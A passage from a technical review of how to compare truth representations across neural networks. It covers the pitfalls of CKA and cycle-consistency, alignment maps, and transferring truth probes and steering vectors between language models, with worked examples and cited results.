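CKA gives a nearly perfect score to the network with no information about truth and almost zero to the network with identical information about truth. This happens because the topic feature is ten times as large as the truth feature, so it has 100 times the variance, and CKA squares that ratio to 10,000.

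The table adds two more cases and the scores from the other measures. The CCA score is the average squared correlation. The nearest-neighbour score uses k = 3, so unrelated networks would average 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Network B represents | CKA | CCA | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| field ±10, no truth | 0.99995 | 1 | 1 |
| field ±10, size ±1, no truth | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1 |
| size ±10, truth ±1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
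| field ±1, truth ±10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.33 |

In the last row, B has the same two features as A but with their sizes swapped, and CKA is only 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can match exactly in their essential features without having a high linear CKA, because each can give those features arbitrary weights. Comparing nearest neighbours works no better than CKA on this example, since a statement's nearest neighbours are those that match it on the largest feature. CCA handles the last row well, but it can't distinguish the second row, where only the topic matches, from the third, where only truth does.

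The factor of ten is invented, but whenever activations vary much more with topic than with truth, CKA on whole activations gives almost no information about whether two networks share a representation of truth.

### Removing the topic first

One remedy is to take minimal pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtract each pair's average activation from both sentences' activations. This removes whatever the two sentences have in common, including their topic. If d is the true sentence's activation minus the false one's, the true sentence ends up at +d/2 and the false one at −d/2. In the third row of the table, only truth remains, and CKA rises from 0.0001 to 1. In the first row, nothing remains in network B, so CKA is undefined. With real activations, the score there would depend on noise.

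Using only the differences d, one per pair, would change what CKA measures. CKA subtracts the average of its inputs, so it would remove any shift from false to true that all pairs share, which is what a single truth direction would produce. It would then compare only the variation between pairs, such as larger differences for familiar facts or a different direction for geography.

The two versions are useful for different purposes. The first gives a score near 1 whenever each network has one dominant direction from false to true, so it adds little to finding a good probe in each network separately. The second can show that two networks agree on how the difference between true and false statements varies from fact to fact, which is stronger evidence of a shared structure. The swapped words can distort either score, because swapping "star" for "planet" changes a sentence's meaning as well as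 its truth value. Adding "The Earth is a planet" and "The Earth is a star" helps, since each word then appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one.

For statements that don't come in pairs, researchers can instead subtract each topic's average activation or use only one topic. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports a similar test of image models, using only images of dog breeds. The models' representations could no longer match just because they separated broad categories, and differences between architectures became visible.

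A third remedy is to project each network's activations onto its own truth subspace, such as the plane that Bürger and colleagues found, and compute CKA on the projections. If each subspace is a single direction, CKA is the squared correlation between the two networks' truth scores. But when both directions are fitted to the same labels, the scores correlate because both separate true statements from false ones. A better test is whether the scores also correlate among the true statements alone and among the false ones alone.

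### Large directions in real networks

Experiments on real networks confirm that the largest directions dominate CKA. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with the smallest. They tested how many they could delete before the difference between the damaged copy and the original exceeded the difference between two BERT models with different random starting points. They also measured how accurately a probe could still classify a sentence's sentiment, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

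| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeds the threshold | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. Weighted CCA looks best here, but it failed a companion test, where on average it rated layer 7 of one BERT model as more similar to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of another.

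Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, explain the difference mathematically. If noise of equal variance replaces principal component k, CKA with the original falls to about

1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

In a close relative of Procrustes distance, the loss depends on λₖ rather than its square. For the first row of the table above, the version of the Procrustes score that Cloos and colleagues use is 0.94, while CKA is 0.99995. They also adjusted random numbers until the numbers matched recordings of monkeys' brain activity. In one dataset, CKA came close to 1 even though a classifier recovered less about the monkey's task from the adjusted numbers than from the recordings.

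In the reverse experiment, *Geometric Stability* (2026) deleted only the largest principal component from synthetic data, and CKA with the original fell from 1.000 to 0.273. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in Llama 2 chat models, changes in CKA between neighbouring layers mostly followed the top three components. Truth will therefore hardly affect the score unless it is among the largest components.

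A low CKA is also inconclusive. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a single point far enough from the rest can sharply lower the CKA between two otherwise identical sets of activations. Moving a group of points can do the same, even if the same flat boundary still separates the group from the others. So if two networks separate true from false along the same direction, but one separates them much more widely, their CKA could be low even though a probe would work on both. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations also pushes CKA towards a low ceiling.

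### Width, depth and chance

CKA can also be high when two networks have nothing in common. If both produced independent random numbers with equal variance, CKA would average roughly

d / (n + d),

where d is the width and n the number of statements. With 1,536 numbers and 90 sentences, that is 0.94. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, which lowers the figure, but by an amount that is hard to know in advance.

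Part of the problem is the diagonal of K and L, which holds each statement's similarity to itself and is large in every network. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* therefore uses a "debiased" CKA, which sets these entries to zero, makes further corrections, and averages about zero for unrelated networks. The choice of estimator can reverse a result. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise or shuffling the pairing of inputs raised ordinary CKA, although both should reduce similarity. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual corrections still leave a bias when researchers record only some of a network's neurons. This is a bigger problem for brains than for language models, where researchers can record every activation.

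Depth inflates scores further because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 29 sets of activations each give 841 comparisons, and the highest of 841 chance scores will be well above their average.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one network's activations in order, shuffle the rows of the other's so that they no longer correspond to the same inputs, and recompute the score. After many shuffles (200 in their synthetic tests), they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

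max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

where s is the original score. For example, an impressive-looking CKA of 0.96 with a threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.2. If they report the highest score over all layers, they apply each shuffle to every layer and take the highest score again, so that the threshold allows for the search.

They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, using 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, chance agreement on that measure is only about 0.01, regardless of width.

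The Aristotelian representation hypothesis holds that networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall arrangement. This is a weaker form of the Platonic claim, because networks with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours. A version of CKA that concentrates on small distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. The hypothesis concerns images and their accompanying texts, and as the worked example shows, agreement about neighbours can come entirely from topic.

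### Internal organisation and benchmarks

Even a well-calibrated CKA would not show that two networks work in the same way. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, an ICML workshop paper, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training goal pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Over 20 random starting points per group, CKA similarity to the ordinary networks was 0.976 in both groups. A second measure, which compared how the neurons were organised based on their responses to the images, fell from 0.958 to 0.502 with specialisation.

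The specialised networks used more separate pathways for different digits and were slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred images (28% against 32%), so the change was not just a relabelling of neurons. CKA did not change partly because it depends on dot products between activations, and a rotation can turn specialised neurons into mixed ones without altering those dot products. Bertram and colleagues still consider CKA informative about what can be read out of a network for a given set of inputs. Two networks could therefore have matching truth subspaces but compute the contents of those subspaces differently.

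No other measure is clearly better overall. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 measures on six tests in which there was some independent reason to call two networks similar or different, such as whether they were trained on correct or random labels. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs, but its results varied from test to test. When the task was to separate BERT models that had learned to rely on different shortcuts in film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 out of 1, while three measures that use nearest neighbours scored 0.64. This test is closer than most of the others to the problem of comparing how networks represent truth, because it involves detecting reliance on one particular feature.

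Replacing the dot product with a nonlinear similarity function does not reliably help either. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) notes that the most common such function gives nearly the same result as linear CKA unless one restricts it to short distances. The paper's proposed measure, which uses only near neighbours, did best on vision models, but ordinary CKA did best on language models.

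### Controls for a claim about truth

Shuffling all the statements is too weak a control for truth because it also destroys agreement about topics, so a score above this baseline may reflect topics alone. Gröger, Wen and Brbić caution that grouped data need restricted shuffles that keep the groups intact. With minimal pairs, one can swap the true and false sentences within a random selection of pairs, in one network only. This keeps the topics matched and removes only the agreement about truth. The control works best after the topic has been removed, because in the worked example losing all agreement about truth lowers CKA by just 0.0001.

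Comparing untrained networks shows how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture. Two networks with random parameters still receive the same words, so within each network, sentences that share many words may have similar activations. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained image classifiers were much more similar to one another than to untrained ones. A claim that networks learn a shared representation of truth needs a similar gap, measured after removing the effect of topic, because networks also learn about topics during training.

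Early layers provide a baseline for judging CKA in later layers of the same networks. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on different sets of images were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones, which suggests that early similarity reflects general features of the input. If CKA between two language models is just as high in layers where no probe can separate true statements from false ones as in layers where probes can, it can't be evidence that the models represent truth similarly. Similarity due to shared representations of truth should appear only at the depths where probes begin to work.

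Finally, researchers should choose the layers and fit any truth subspace on one set of statements, then compute CKA on another, preferably about different topics. Many datasets of true and false statements have only a few hundred items, so a result from one may depend heavily on which facts it contains. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) needed about 10,000 images for stable values of linear CKA and 30,000 for a version that emphasises short distances. That version's values also depended more on the particular images.

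## Alignment maps and cycle-consistency tests

An alignment map is a function that turns one network's activations into another's. Researchers can use it to move a truth direction from the first network into the second and check whether it still works there. A CKA score doesn't allow this test because it doesn't identify which direction in one network corresponds to the truth direction in the other.

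### Fitting a map on paired activations

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of two image networks that both recognise a Persian cat. One encodes it as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, and the other as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65. The lists have nothing in common except that they came from the same cat, which makes it possible to map one network's activations to the other's. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and record the activations in pairs. For language models, they usually take the activation at the last token of each text.

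They then look for the matrix M and offset b that best predict network B's activations from network A's, by minimising

Σ ‖h_B(x) − M h_A(x) − b‖² + α‖M‖²,

where the sum runs over the texts x. The second term, called a ridge penalty, keeps the entries of M small. Some such restraint is necessary because a map from 1,536 numbers to 3,072 has about 4.7 million entries, far more than the number of texts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used 12,800 pieces of text from Wikipedia and chose α on another 3,200.

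The text used to fit a map affects what a successful transfer shows. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their map without any statements labelled true or false, so if it transfers a truth direction from one network to the other, the two networks must already represent truth in corresponding ways. If researchers instead fit a map on TruthfulQA answers, they will be testing it on the kind of text they used to fit it.

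### Rotation, affine and unrestricted maps

The strictest common choice is a rotation, which may include a reflection. It preserves all distances and angles, so it fits well only if both networks arrange the inputs in the same shape. The best rotation has an exact formula, R = U Vᵀ, and is called the orthogonal Procrustes map. U and V come from the singular value decomposition U S Vᵀ of the matrix C = Σ h_B(x) h_A(x)ᵀ, computed from centred activations. The formula keeps the rotations U and V and drops S, which only stretches.

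The formula with M and b above is an affine map. It can also stretch, squeeze and shear, so a feature may be large in one network and small in the other. Using it still means assuming that each of B's numbers is roughly a weighted sum of A's. This is natural for truth directions, because a linear probe also computes a weighted sum.

An unrestricted map requires only that A's activation determine B's. This is nearly always true, because different sentences almost always produce different activations. A flexible enough function could identify the sentence from A's activation and look up B's activation for it, so it would fit perfectly even if A did not represent truth at all. In practice, there is too little data to learn such a function. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) tested a non-linear map that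 builds each layer of one model from a mixture of the other's layers. This map predicted activations better than maps that paired layers one to one, but a neural network with no built-in structure did worse than all the variants it was compared with.

Rotations work almost as well as the best linear maps between real language models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed a vector for each word that, when added to the activations at a given layer, most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation on the vectors of 6,000 words in two models from different families, used it to map the vectors of 300 other words from the first model to the second, and steered the second model with the results. They looked mainly at the side effects on other words. For example, steering towards "dog" should also promote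 "puppy" more than "carburetor". Over 56 combinations of models, the side effects of a rotated vector had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the second model's own vector in late layers. The best linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of its score. Most of the remaining difference came from rescaling individual axes.

Two alignment maps can have similar effects while both have much less effect than the receiving network's own vectors. When Murphy and Brostow moved vectors between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text, a rotation achieved about 85% of a linear map's effect but only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving network's own vectors.

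Murphy and Brostow also explain why angles are meaningful in these networks. With layer normalisation, adjusting the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream can compensate for rotating or uniformly scaling it, but not for stretching or shearing it. Angles are therefore well defined within one network, but a second network need not have the same ones. They conjecture that the angles match across networks because both learn the same relations among concepts, as in the Platonic representation hypothesis. They tested single words and image classes, so their results don't establish whether truth directions also agree up to a rotation.

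### What cycle-consistency measures

Let f be a map from network A to network B, and g a map from B to A. The maps are cycle-consistent if going to B and back returns the starting point. The cycle error is

E_cycle = average of ‖g(f(h_A)) − h_A‖²,

and R² = 1 − E_cycle / (total variance of h_A) puts it on a scale where 1 is a perfect return. The one-way error is

E_one-way = average of ‖f(h_A(x)) − h_B(x)‖².

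Only the second formula uses network B's real activations. Researchers can therefore compute the cycle error without paired inputs, which makes it attractive when pairs are scarce. But for the same reason, the cycle error does not measure whether f's output resembles B's activations for the same text.

For three networks, the loop runs from A to B to C and back to A:

E_loop = average of ‖G_CA(G_BC(G_AB(h_A))) − h_A‖²,

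where G_AB is the map from A to B, and so on. Longer loops work the same way. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) contains a proof of what a perfect score means for invertible linear maps. Every loop returns to its start exactly when all the networks fit into one common coordinate system, so that each map amounts to going from one network into that system and out to another. The paper adds that passing the test does not show that the common system is meaningful.

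The test also requires researchers to fit each map separately. If they fit only A to B and B to C, and combine these to get from A to C, the loop closes automatically. Loops also close automatically in methods that map every network into a single shared space, as in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) and *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026). These methods are practical because the number of maps grows only in proportion to the number of networks, but their perfect loops are not evidence of shared geometry.

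A more informative version of the test compares a composed map with a direct one. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) describes rotations between models that embed both images and text. For every set of three models and on three image datasets, rotating from model A to B and then to C gave almost the same performance as a rotation fitted directly from A to C. This test is harder to pass by accident than one that checks for a return to the starting point, because the direct map depends on C's real activations.

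### A good cycle without shared truth

Suppose network A's activations have two independent coordinates, topic with variance 100 and truth with variance 1, for a total variance of 101.

If B represents only topic, the best f keeps the topic and drops the truth value. The return map g can restore the topic but can only set the truth value to its mean. The cycle error is the lost variance, 1 out of a total of 101, so R² = 1 − 1/101 ≈ 0.99 even though B contains no information about truth.

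If B represents only truth, the round trip loses the topic, so the error is 100 and R² = 1 − 100/101 ≈ 0.01. The cycle test fails almost completely, even though a probe for truth would work equally well in both networks. Good cycle consistency is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a shared representation of truth.

Rotations cause a different problem. Let B have the same two coordinates as A, and let f rotate the plane by 90 degrees, sending A's truth axis to B's topic axis and A's topic axis to B's truth axis. If g reverses the rotation, the cycle is perfect. But B's truth probe, applied to the mapped activations, now measures topic and does no better than guessing. The mistake shows up in the one-way error, which is 202, twice the total variance, giving an R² of −1.

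| What the maps do | Cycle R² | B's truth probe on the mapped activations |
|---|---|---|
| keep topic, lose truth | 0.99 | no truth to read |
| keep truth, lose topic | 0.01 | works |
| exchange topic and truth, then exchange them back | 1 | guesses |

A rotation followed by its inverse gives a perfect cycle, even if the rotation is random. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) makes the same point about networks that compress recordings of human motion. It gives a family of maps that arbitrarily reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, all with the same cycle error.

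Fitting both maps on paired activations rules out the exchange of axes, but the cycle test can still overstate how well the networks align. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 in both networks, and its values in the two have a correlation of 0.7. Least squares multiplies the feature by 0.7 in each direction, so the round trip multiplies it by 0.49. The one-way R² is 0.49, while the cycle R² is 1 − (1 − 0.49)² ≈ 0.74.

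If the networks differ in width, the result also depends on where the cycle starts. A linear map from 1,536 dimensions to 3,072 can place the smaller space anywhere inside the larger one, and a second map can recover it without loss. A linear round trip that starts from the wider network keeps at most 1,536 of its 3,072 dimensions. Maps trained to minimise the cycle error will discard the dimensions with the least variance, so R² may remain high even if those dimensions encode truth. The Procrustes formula still works for unequal widths, but the map from the wider network to the narrower one discards everything outside the subspace it has matched.

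### Cycles in trained networks

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured how a round trip between two models' activation spaces affects next-token prediction. They fitted affine maps between a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family. They then ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the activations to the other model's space, and used the other model's later layers to predict the next token. The table gives the prediction loss, where lower is better. In the last two columns, the activations were mapped to the other model's space and back before the original model continued.

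| Models A and B | A alone | B alone | A to B | A to B to A | B to A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Starting from the smaller model, the round trip worsens results by less than 1% for every pair. The one-way results vary much more between pairs. With GPT-2, the combined model predicts about as well as the small model alone, so the map seems to have carried over nearly everything useful from the small model. With Gemma, the combined model is much worse than either model alone. The cycle test does not distinguish these cases, partly because Chen and colleagues included the cycle error in the maps' training loss.

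Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tested whether cycle-consistency can substitute for alignment. Their main experiments used three vision networks and ImageNet photographs, with a sparse autoencoder trained for each network. To translate between two networks, they used the first network's autoencoder to turn an activation into a short list of active concepts, and the second's to turn that list into an activation of the second network.

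They trained these autoencoders with different objectives and gave each a translation score, which measured how well translated activations matched the second network's and supported the same probes and interventions. With no objective linking the networks, the score was 0.137. Training on the one-way error raised it to 0.728, while training on the cycle error lowered it to 0.072. A second score, which measured whether the same concept had the same meaning in both autoencoders, was zero after cycle training.

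Dhimoila and colleagues also measured the cycle R² of models trained in other ways. It was between 0.4 and 0.6 for all of them except the one trained on the one-way error, which scored only 0.121 despite being among the best at translating. They conclude that cycle-consistency is not a reliable proxy for alignment. The score may be low because the return trip feeds an autoencoder translated activations, whereas it was trained on real ones.

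For purely linear autoencoders, the cycle error provably doesn't link the networks, because it is minimized by finding the directions of largest variation in each network separately. A small share of real pairs solved the problem. When only one input in a hundred had a known partner, and an added objective matched the overall distributions of activations, the translation score was 0.732. The reason for the failure doesn't depend on images, but the cycle experiments used images and one type of autoencoder, so the exact scores may not carry over to language models.

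### Cycles of nearest neighbours

CYCLE-KNN also makes a round trip, but without fitting any map. Huh and colleagues listed it among their similarity measures, and Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, used it to ask in which direction networks converge. Take item i, find its k nearest neighbours in network Y, and then find the k nearest neighbours of each of those in network X. The cycle succeeds if i is among them:

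CYCLE-KNN(X → Y) = share of items i for which i ∈ kNN_X(j) for some j ∈ kNN_Y(i).

The error of a fitted map depends on the distance between the starting vector and the vector it returns. CYCLE-KNN instead returns a set of items and uses the known pairing of inputs at every step, so exchanging two axes can't produce a misleading result. It is still insensitive to truth whenever topic determines which statements are neighbours.

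The score can differ between X → Y and Y → X. Zhang and colleagues compared 58 models of images, text and three-dimensional shapes, using the best pair of layers in each direction and setting k to 10. The average score was 0.577 from vision to language and 0.566 from language to vision, and the vision-to-language score was higher in 530 of 638 pairs of models. The scores were 0.628 from shapes to language and 0.598 from language to shapes. They infer that other kinds of network move towards the structure of language.

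The formula gives little support for that reading. Every successful cycle is a pair (i, j) in which j is a neighbour of i in Y and i is a neighbour of j in X, and starting from the other network yields the same pairs. The count in one direction is the number of different items that occur as i, and in the other it is the number that occur as j. If the only successful cycles are those of three items through one central item, the counts are three and one. The gap therefore depends on how unevenly neighbours are distributed, and Zhang and colleagues' simulations confirm that a difference in density is enough to produce it. With k = 1 the two counts must be equal unless there are ties, yet they report a gap of the same sign there too. The gap also did not depend on model size, although a movement towards language should presumably go further in more capable models.

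### Moving a probe or a steering vector

A better test of shared truth representations is to take a direction from network A, move it to network B with a map fitted without truth labels, and check whether it still works there. Probes and steering vectors need different rules for this transfer, which Sadeghi and Becker derive as follows.

If h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b, then adding a steering vector δ in A shifts the mapped activation by M_AB δ, because the offset b cancels. So the steering rule uses the forward map:

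δ_B = M_AB δ_A.

To get a probe's score, w_A·h_A, from B's activations, one substitutes h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b′, which gives (M_BAᵀ w_A)·h_B plus a constant. The probe rule therefore uses the transpose of the reverse map:

w_B = M_BAᵀ w_A.

The rules give the same vector for a rotation and its inverse, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose B has the same two coordinates as A, except that the second is ten times as large. The steering rule turns (1, 1) into (1, 10), while the probe rule turns it into (1, 0.1). These vectors are about 79 degrees apart. Because the second coordinate's values are larger in B, the probe needs a smaller weight on that coordinate and the steering vector needs a larger push along it.

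Sadeghi and Becker applied the rules to three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, at a layer slightly less than halfway through each. They tested three concepts: truthfulness, using TruthfulQA; sentiment, using restaurant and business reviews; and "unknown", which separated trivia questions that a model failed in all six attempts from the rest. Most of those failures were refusals to answer, so "unknown" largely reflects whether the model will abstain. For probes, the table gives the moved probe's AUC above 0.5 as a share of that of the receiving model's own probe. For steering, it gives the effect of the moved difference of means relative to that of the receiving model's own, when both disturb unrelated text equally.

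| Concept | Probes | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| "Unknown" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

All three concepts transferred to some extent in every pair of models, and probes generally transferred better than steering vectors. The comparison between the columns is only approximate, because AUC changes little near its maximum and a probe can lose much of its separation while keeping most of its AUC. The probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65 to 79% of their separation, measured in standard deviations. By this measure, probes still transferred better than steering vectors in all six pairs for truthfulness, but in only three of the six for sentiment. Nine of these twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

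The controls show that the choice of rule matters. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUC, and one was slightly reversed. Truthfulness vectors moved out of Gemma with the probe rule did not steer the other models at all. A rotation moved truthfulness probes as well as the affine maps did, keeping 80 to 93% of their above-chance AUC. This is the most direct evidence here that truth directions agree roughly up to a rotation, though Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with a rotation.

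On TruthfulQA, the maps explained only 13 to 26% of the variance in the receiving model's activations, yet the truthfulness probes kept most of their AUC. This resembles the case in the worked example where a map loses information about topic but preserves information about truth. The poor fit may account for some of the loss in steering, so a weak steering effect need not mean that the models represent truthfulness differently.

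A moved direction can also work without resembling the receiving model's own. The sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-of-means vector, but achieved about 70% of its effect. The truthfulness probes were built from TruthfulQA and tested only on it, so they may partly detect how its false answers are worded. A good map would transfer sensitivity to wording as readily as a representation of truth.

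### Which other features transfer

Sudakov and colleagues transferred probes that detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions among seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With their non-linear map, the average AUC was 0.66 to 0.69, depending on whether the source or target model was larger. A version of the map that paired layers by depth scored 0.65 to 0.66, and separate linear maps for each pair of layers scored about 0.60. The extra flexibility helped a little, but the transferred probes were still weak.

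Chen and colleagues found that some probes transfer between models in the same family with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on mapped activations from the larger model as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Vectors that make Gemma answer in another language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

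Chen and colleagues also sorted GPT-2's features into two groups by rewriting sentences to keep their structure but change their content. They called a feature structural if it stayed active after the rewriting, like one that responds to the last comma in a list, and semantic if it did not, like one that responds to animals. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. Truth would count as semantic by this test, since changing "star" to "planet" can make a sentence false without changing its structure. Chen and colleagues did not test truth, so their results don't show whether it would transfer well or badly.

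## What comparisons of networks on truth have found

Most comparisons of separately trained networks use general text, so they provide little evidence about truth. A few use statements or questions with known answers, but they variously label whether a statement is true, whether a network's own answer is correct, or whether an answer agrees with a given document. Some of the disagreement among their findings comes from this difference in labels.

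### Angles between kinds of fact

Vicidomini compared how 14 networks represent the truth of statements given as input, without fitting a map between the networks. The CounterFact dataset groups facts by relation, such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer or the continent a place belongs to. For each of 33 relations, Vicidomini took 60 minimal pairs of true and false sentences and computed the main axis of difference between them, at the layer where truth was easiest to decode. The cosines between pairs of axes form a table of 528 distinct values for each network. These cosines don't depend on a network's width or coordinates, so the tables of any two networks are directly comparable.

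The measure of agreement is the correlation between two networks' lists of cosines. It is high if relations whose axes are close together in one network also have axes close together in the other. Each axis contributes to 32 cosines, so the cosines aren't independent. Vicidomini therefore tested significance by shuffling the names of the relations in one network's table of cosines and recomputing the correlation (a Mantel test).

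An axis computed from squared differences can point either way, and flipping it reverses the sign of all its cosines with other axes. In an earlier version with eight relations, Vicidomini used each relation's own labels to decide which end was "true". This was unreliable for relations the model had barely learned. When Vicidomini drew six new samples of sentences for one Qwen model, three of the resulting tables of cosines correlated negatively with the original. The final version uses the leading eigenvector of the table, which roughly means choosing directions so that as many axes as possible point the same way.

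Two tables can also differ because 60 pairs are too few to locate an axis precisely. To allow for this, Vicidomini built four tables per model from different samples of sentences. The average correlation among a model's own tables is its reliability, r. If two networks had the same underlying arrangement and independent measurement errors, their tables would be expected to correlate at √(r_A r_B), so the corrected agreement is

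observed correlation / √(r_A r_B).

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, for example, the ceiling is 0.85, and an observed correlation of 0.68 becomes 0.80.

The axis for a relation that a model knows nothing about is mostly noise. Vicidomini therefore compared two models only on relations whose axes reached an AUC of 0.6 in both. This threshold made the most difference for OLMo-2-1B, for which as few as 13 of the 33 relations passed. OLMo-2-1B's reliability rose from 0.586 on all relations to 0.905 on those that passed. Across the 14 models, reliability with the threshold ranged from 0.764 to 0.917.

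Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models and significant at the 5% level for all but one. The corrected agreement averaged 0.798 and ranged from 0.488 to 0.983. Since the reliabilities average 0.87, the mean before correction must have been roughly 0.7.

Models from the same family agreed somewhat more, averaging 0.861 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.786 over the 76 pairs from different families. Vicidomini puts this difference at 3.8 standard errors, but 91 pairs drawn from 14 models are not independent observations. Ten of the 15 same-family pairs are between Qwen models, and not all five Qwen models were trained separately. The highest agreement, 0.983, is between Qwen2.5-3B and its own instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning had a larger effect on Gemma-2-2b. The tuned version agreed with its base model at 0.882 but averaged only 0.670 over all the other models, the lowest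 average of the fourteen.

The results did not support Vicidomini's advance prediction that the models share an arrangement because some of them learned from similar teachers. Meta and Google trained their small Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 models partly on the outputs of larger models. The two Llama 3.2 models and the base Gemma model averaged between 0.761 and 0.789, lower than OLMo-2-1B (0.804) and TinyLlama (0.817), which had no teacher. Overlap in the training text remains a possible cause.

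### Shared truth or shared topics

Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in any pair would leave the finished table unchanged, because the axis comes from squared differences and the rule for choosing its ends uses only the other axes. The labels matter only for choosing the layer and applying the knowledge threshold. The agreement therefore concerns how networks arrange the differences between paired sentences, of which truth is only one.

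The similarity between axes may also come from the words themselves. Suppose many of the mother-tongue pairs and many of the pairs about official languages contrast "French" with "English". If attention carries information about these words to the full stop, the main axis for both relations may be the difference between French and English. The two axes would then lie close together in any network that represents the languages consistently, whether or not it represents truth. Vicidomini does describe the language relations as a block, with the axis for continents pointing against it.

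The knowledge threshold excludes some of these cases, because an axis with no connection to truth should have an AUC near 0.5. But the threshold is only 0.6, so an axis that separates French from English could pass it if "French" were the right answer more often than the wrong one.

Vicidomini used early layers as a control for such effects of wording. Before the first layer, all 528 cosines were exactly 1, which Vicidomini takes to mean that the arrangement does not come from the words. But this control could not have failed, because the two activations at the full stop are still identical at this stage and every difference is zero. An axis fitted to zeros is arbitrary, and the software presumably returned the same default vector for every relation.

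Just after the first few layers, agreement between models averaged 0.027 over 55 comparisons and never exceeded 0.112. But at that depth, even tables from the same model hardly correlated with each other (averages from −0.040 to 0.116), so there was no stable arrangement to compare. The control shows that the shared arrangement forms in later layers, but not whether attention has by then moved information about truth to the full stop or only information about the words.

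A further check is also ambiguous. When Vicidomini left out the full stop and took the activation at the last word instead, the overall truth axis turned by more than 60 degrees, but the new table of angles still had a correlation of 0.775 with the old one. Vicidomini presents this as evidence that the arrangement is robust. However, the last word is the one that differs between the sentences, so a stable table would also be expected if the arrangement came from the words.

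A high correlation also does not mean that the angles are equal. If two networks had the same table of cosines, a single rotation would carry all 33 axes of one onto those of the other. But correlation ignores the average and spread of the cosines. Cosines of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in one network correlate perfectly with 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in another, even though the angles range from 66 to 78 degrees in the first and from 26 to 60 degrees in the second.

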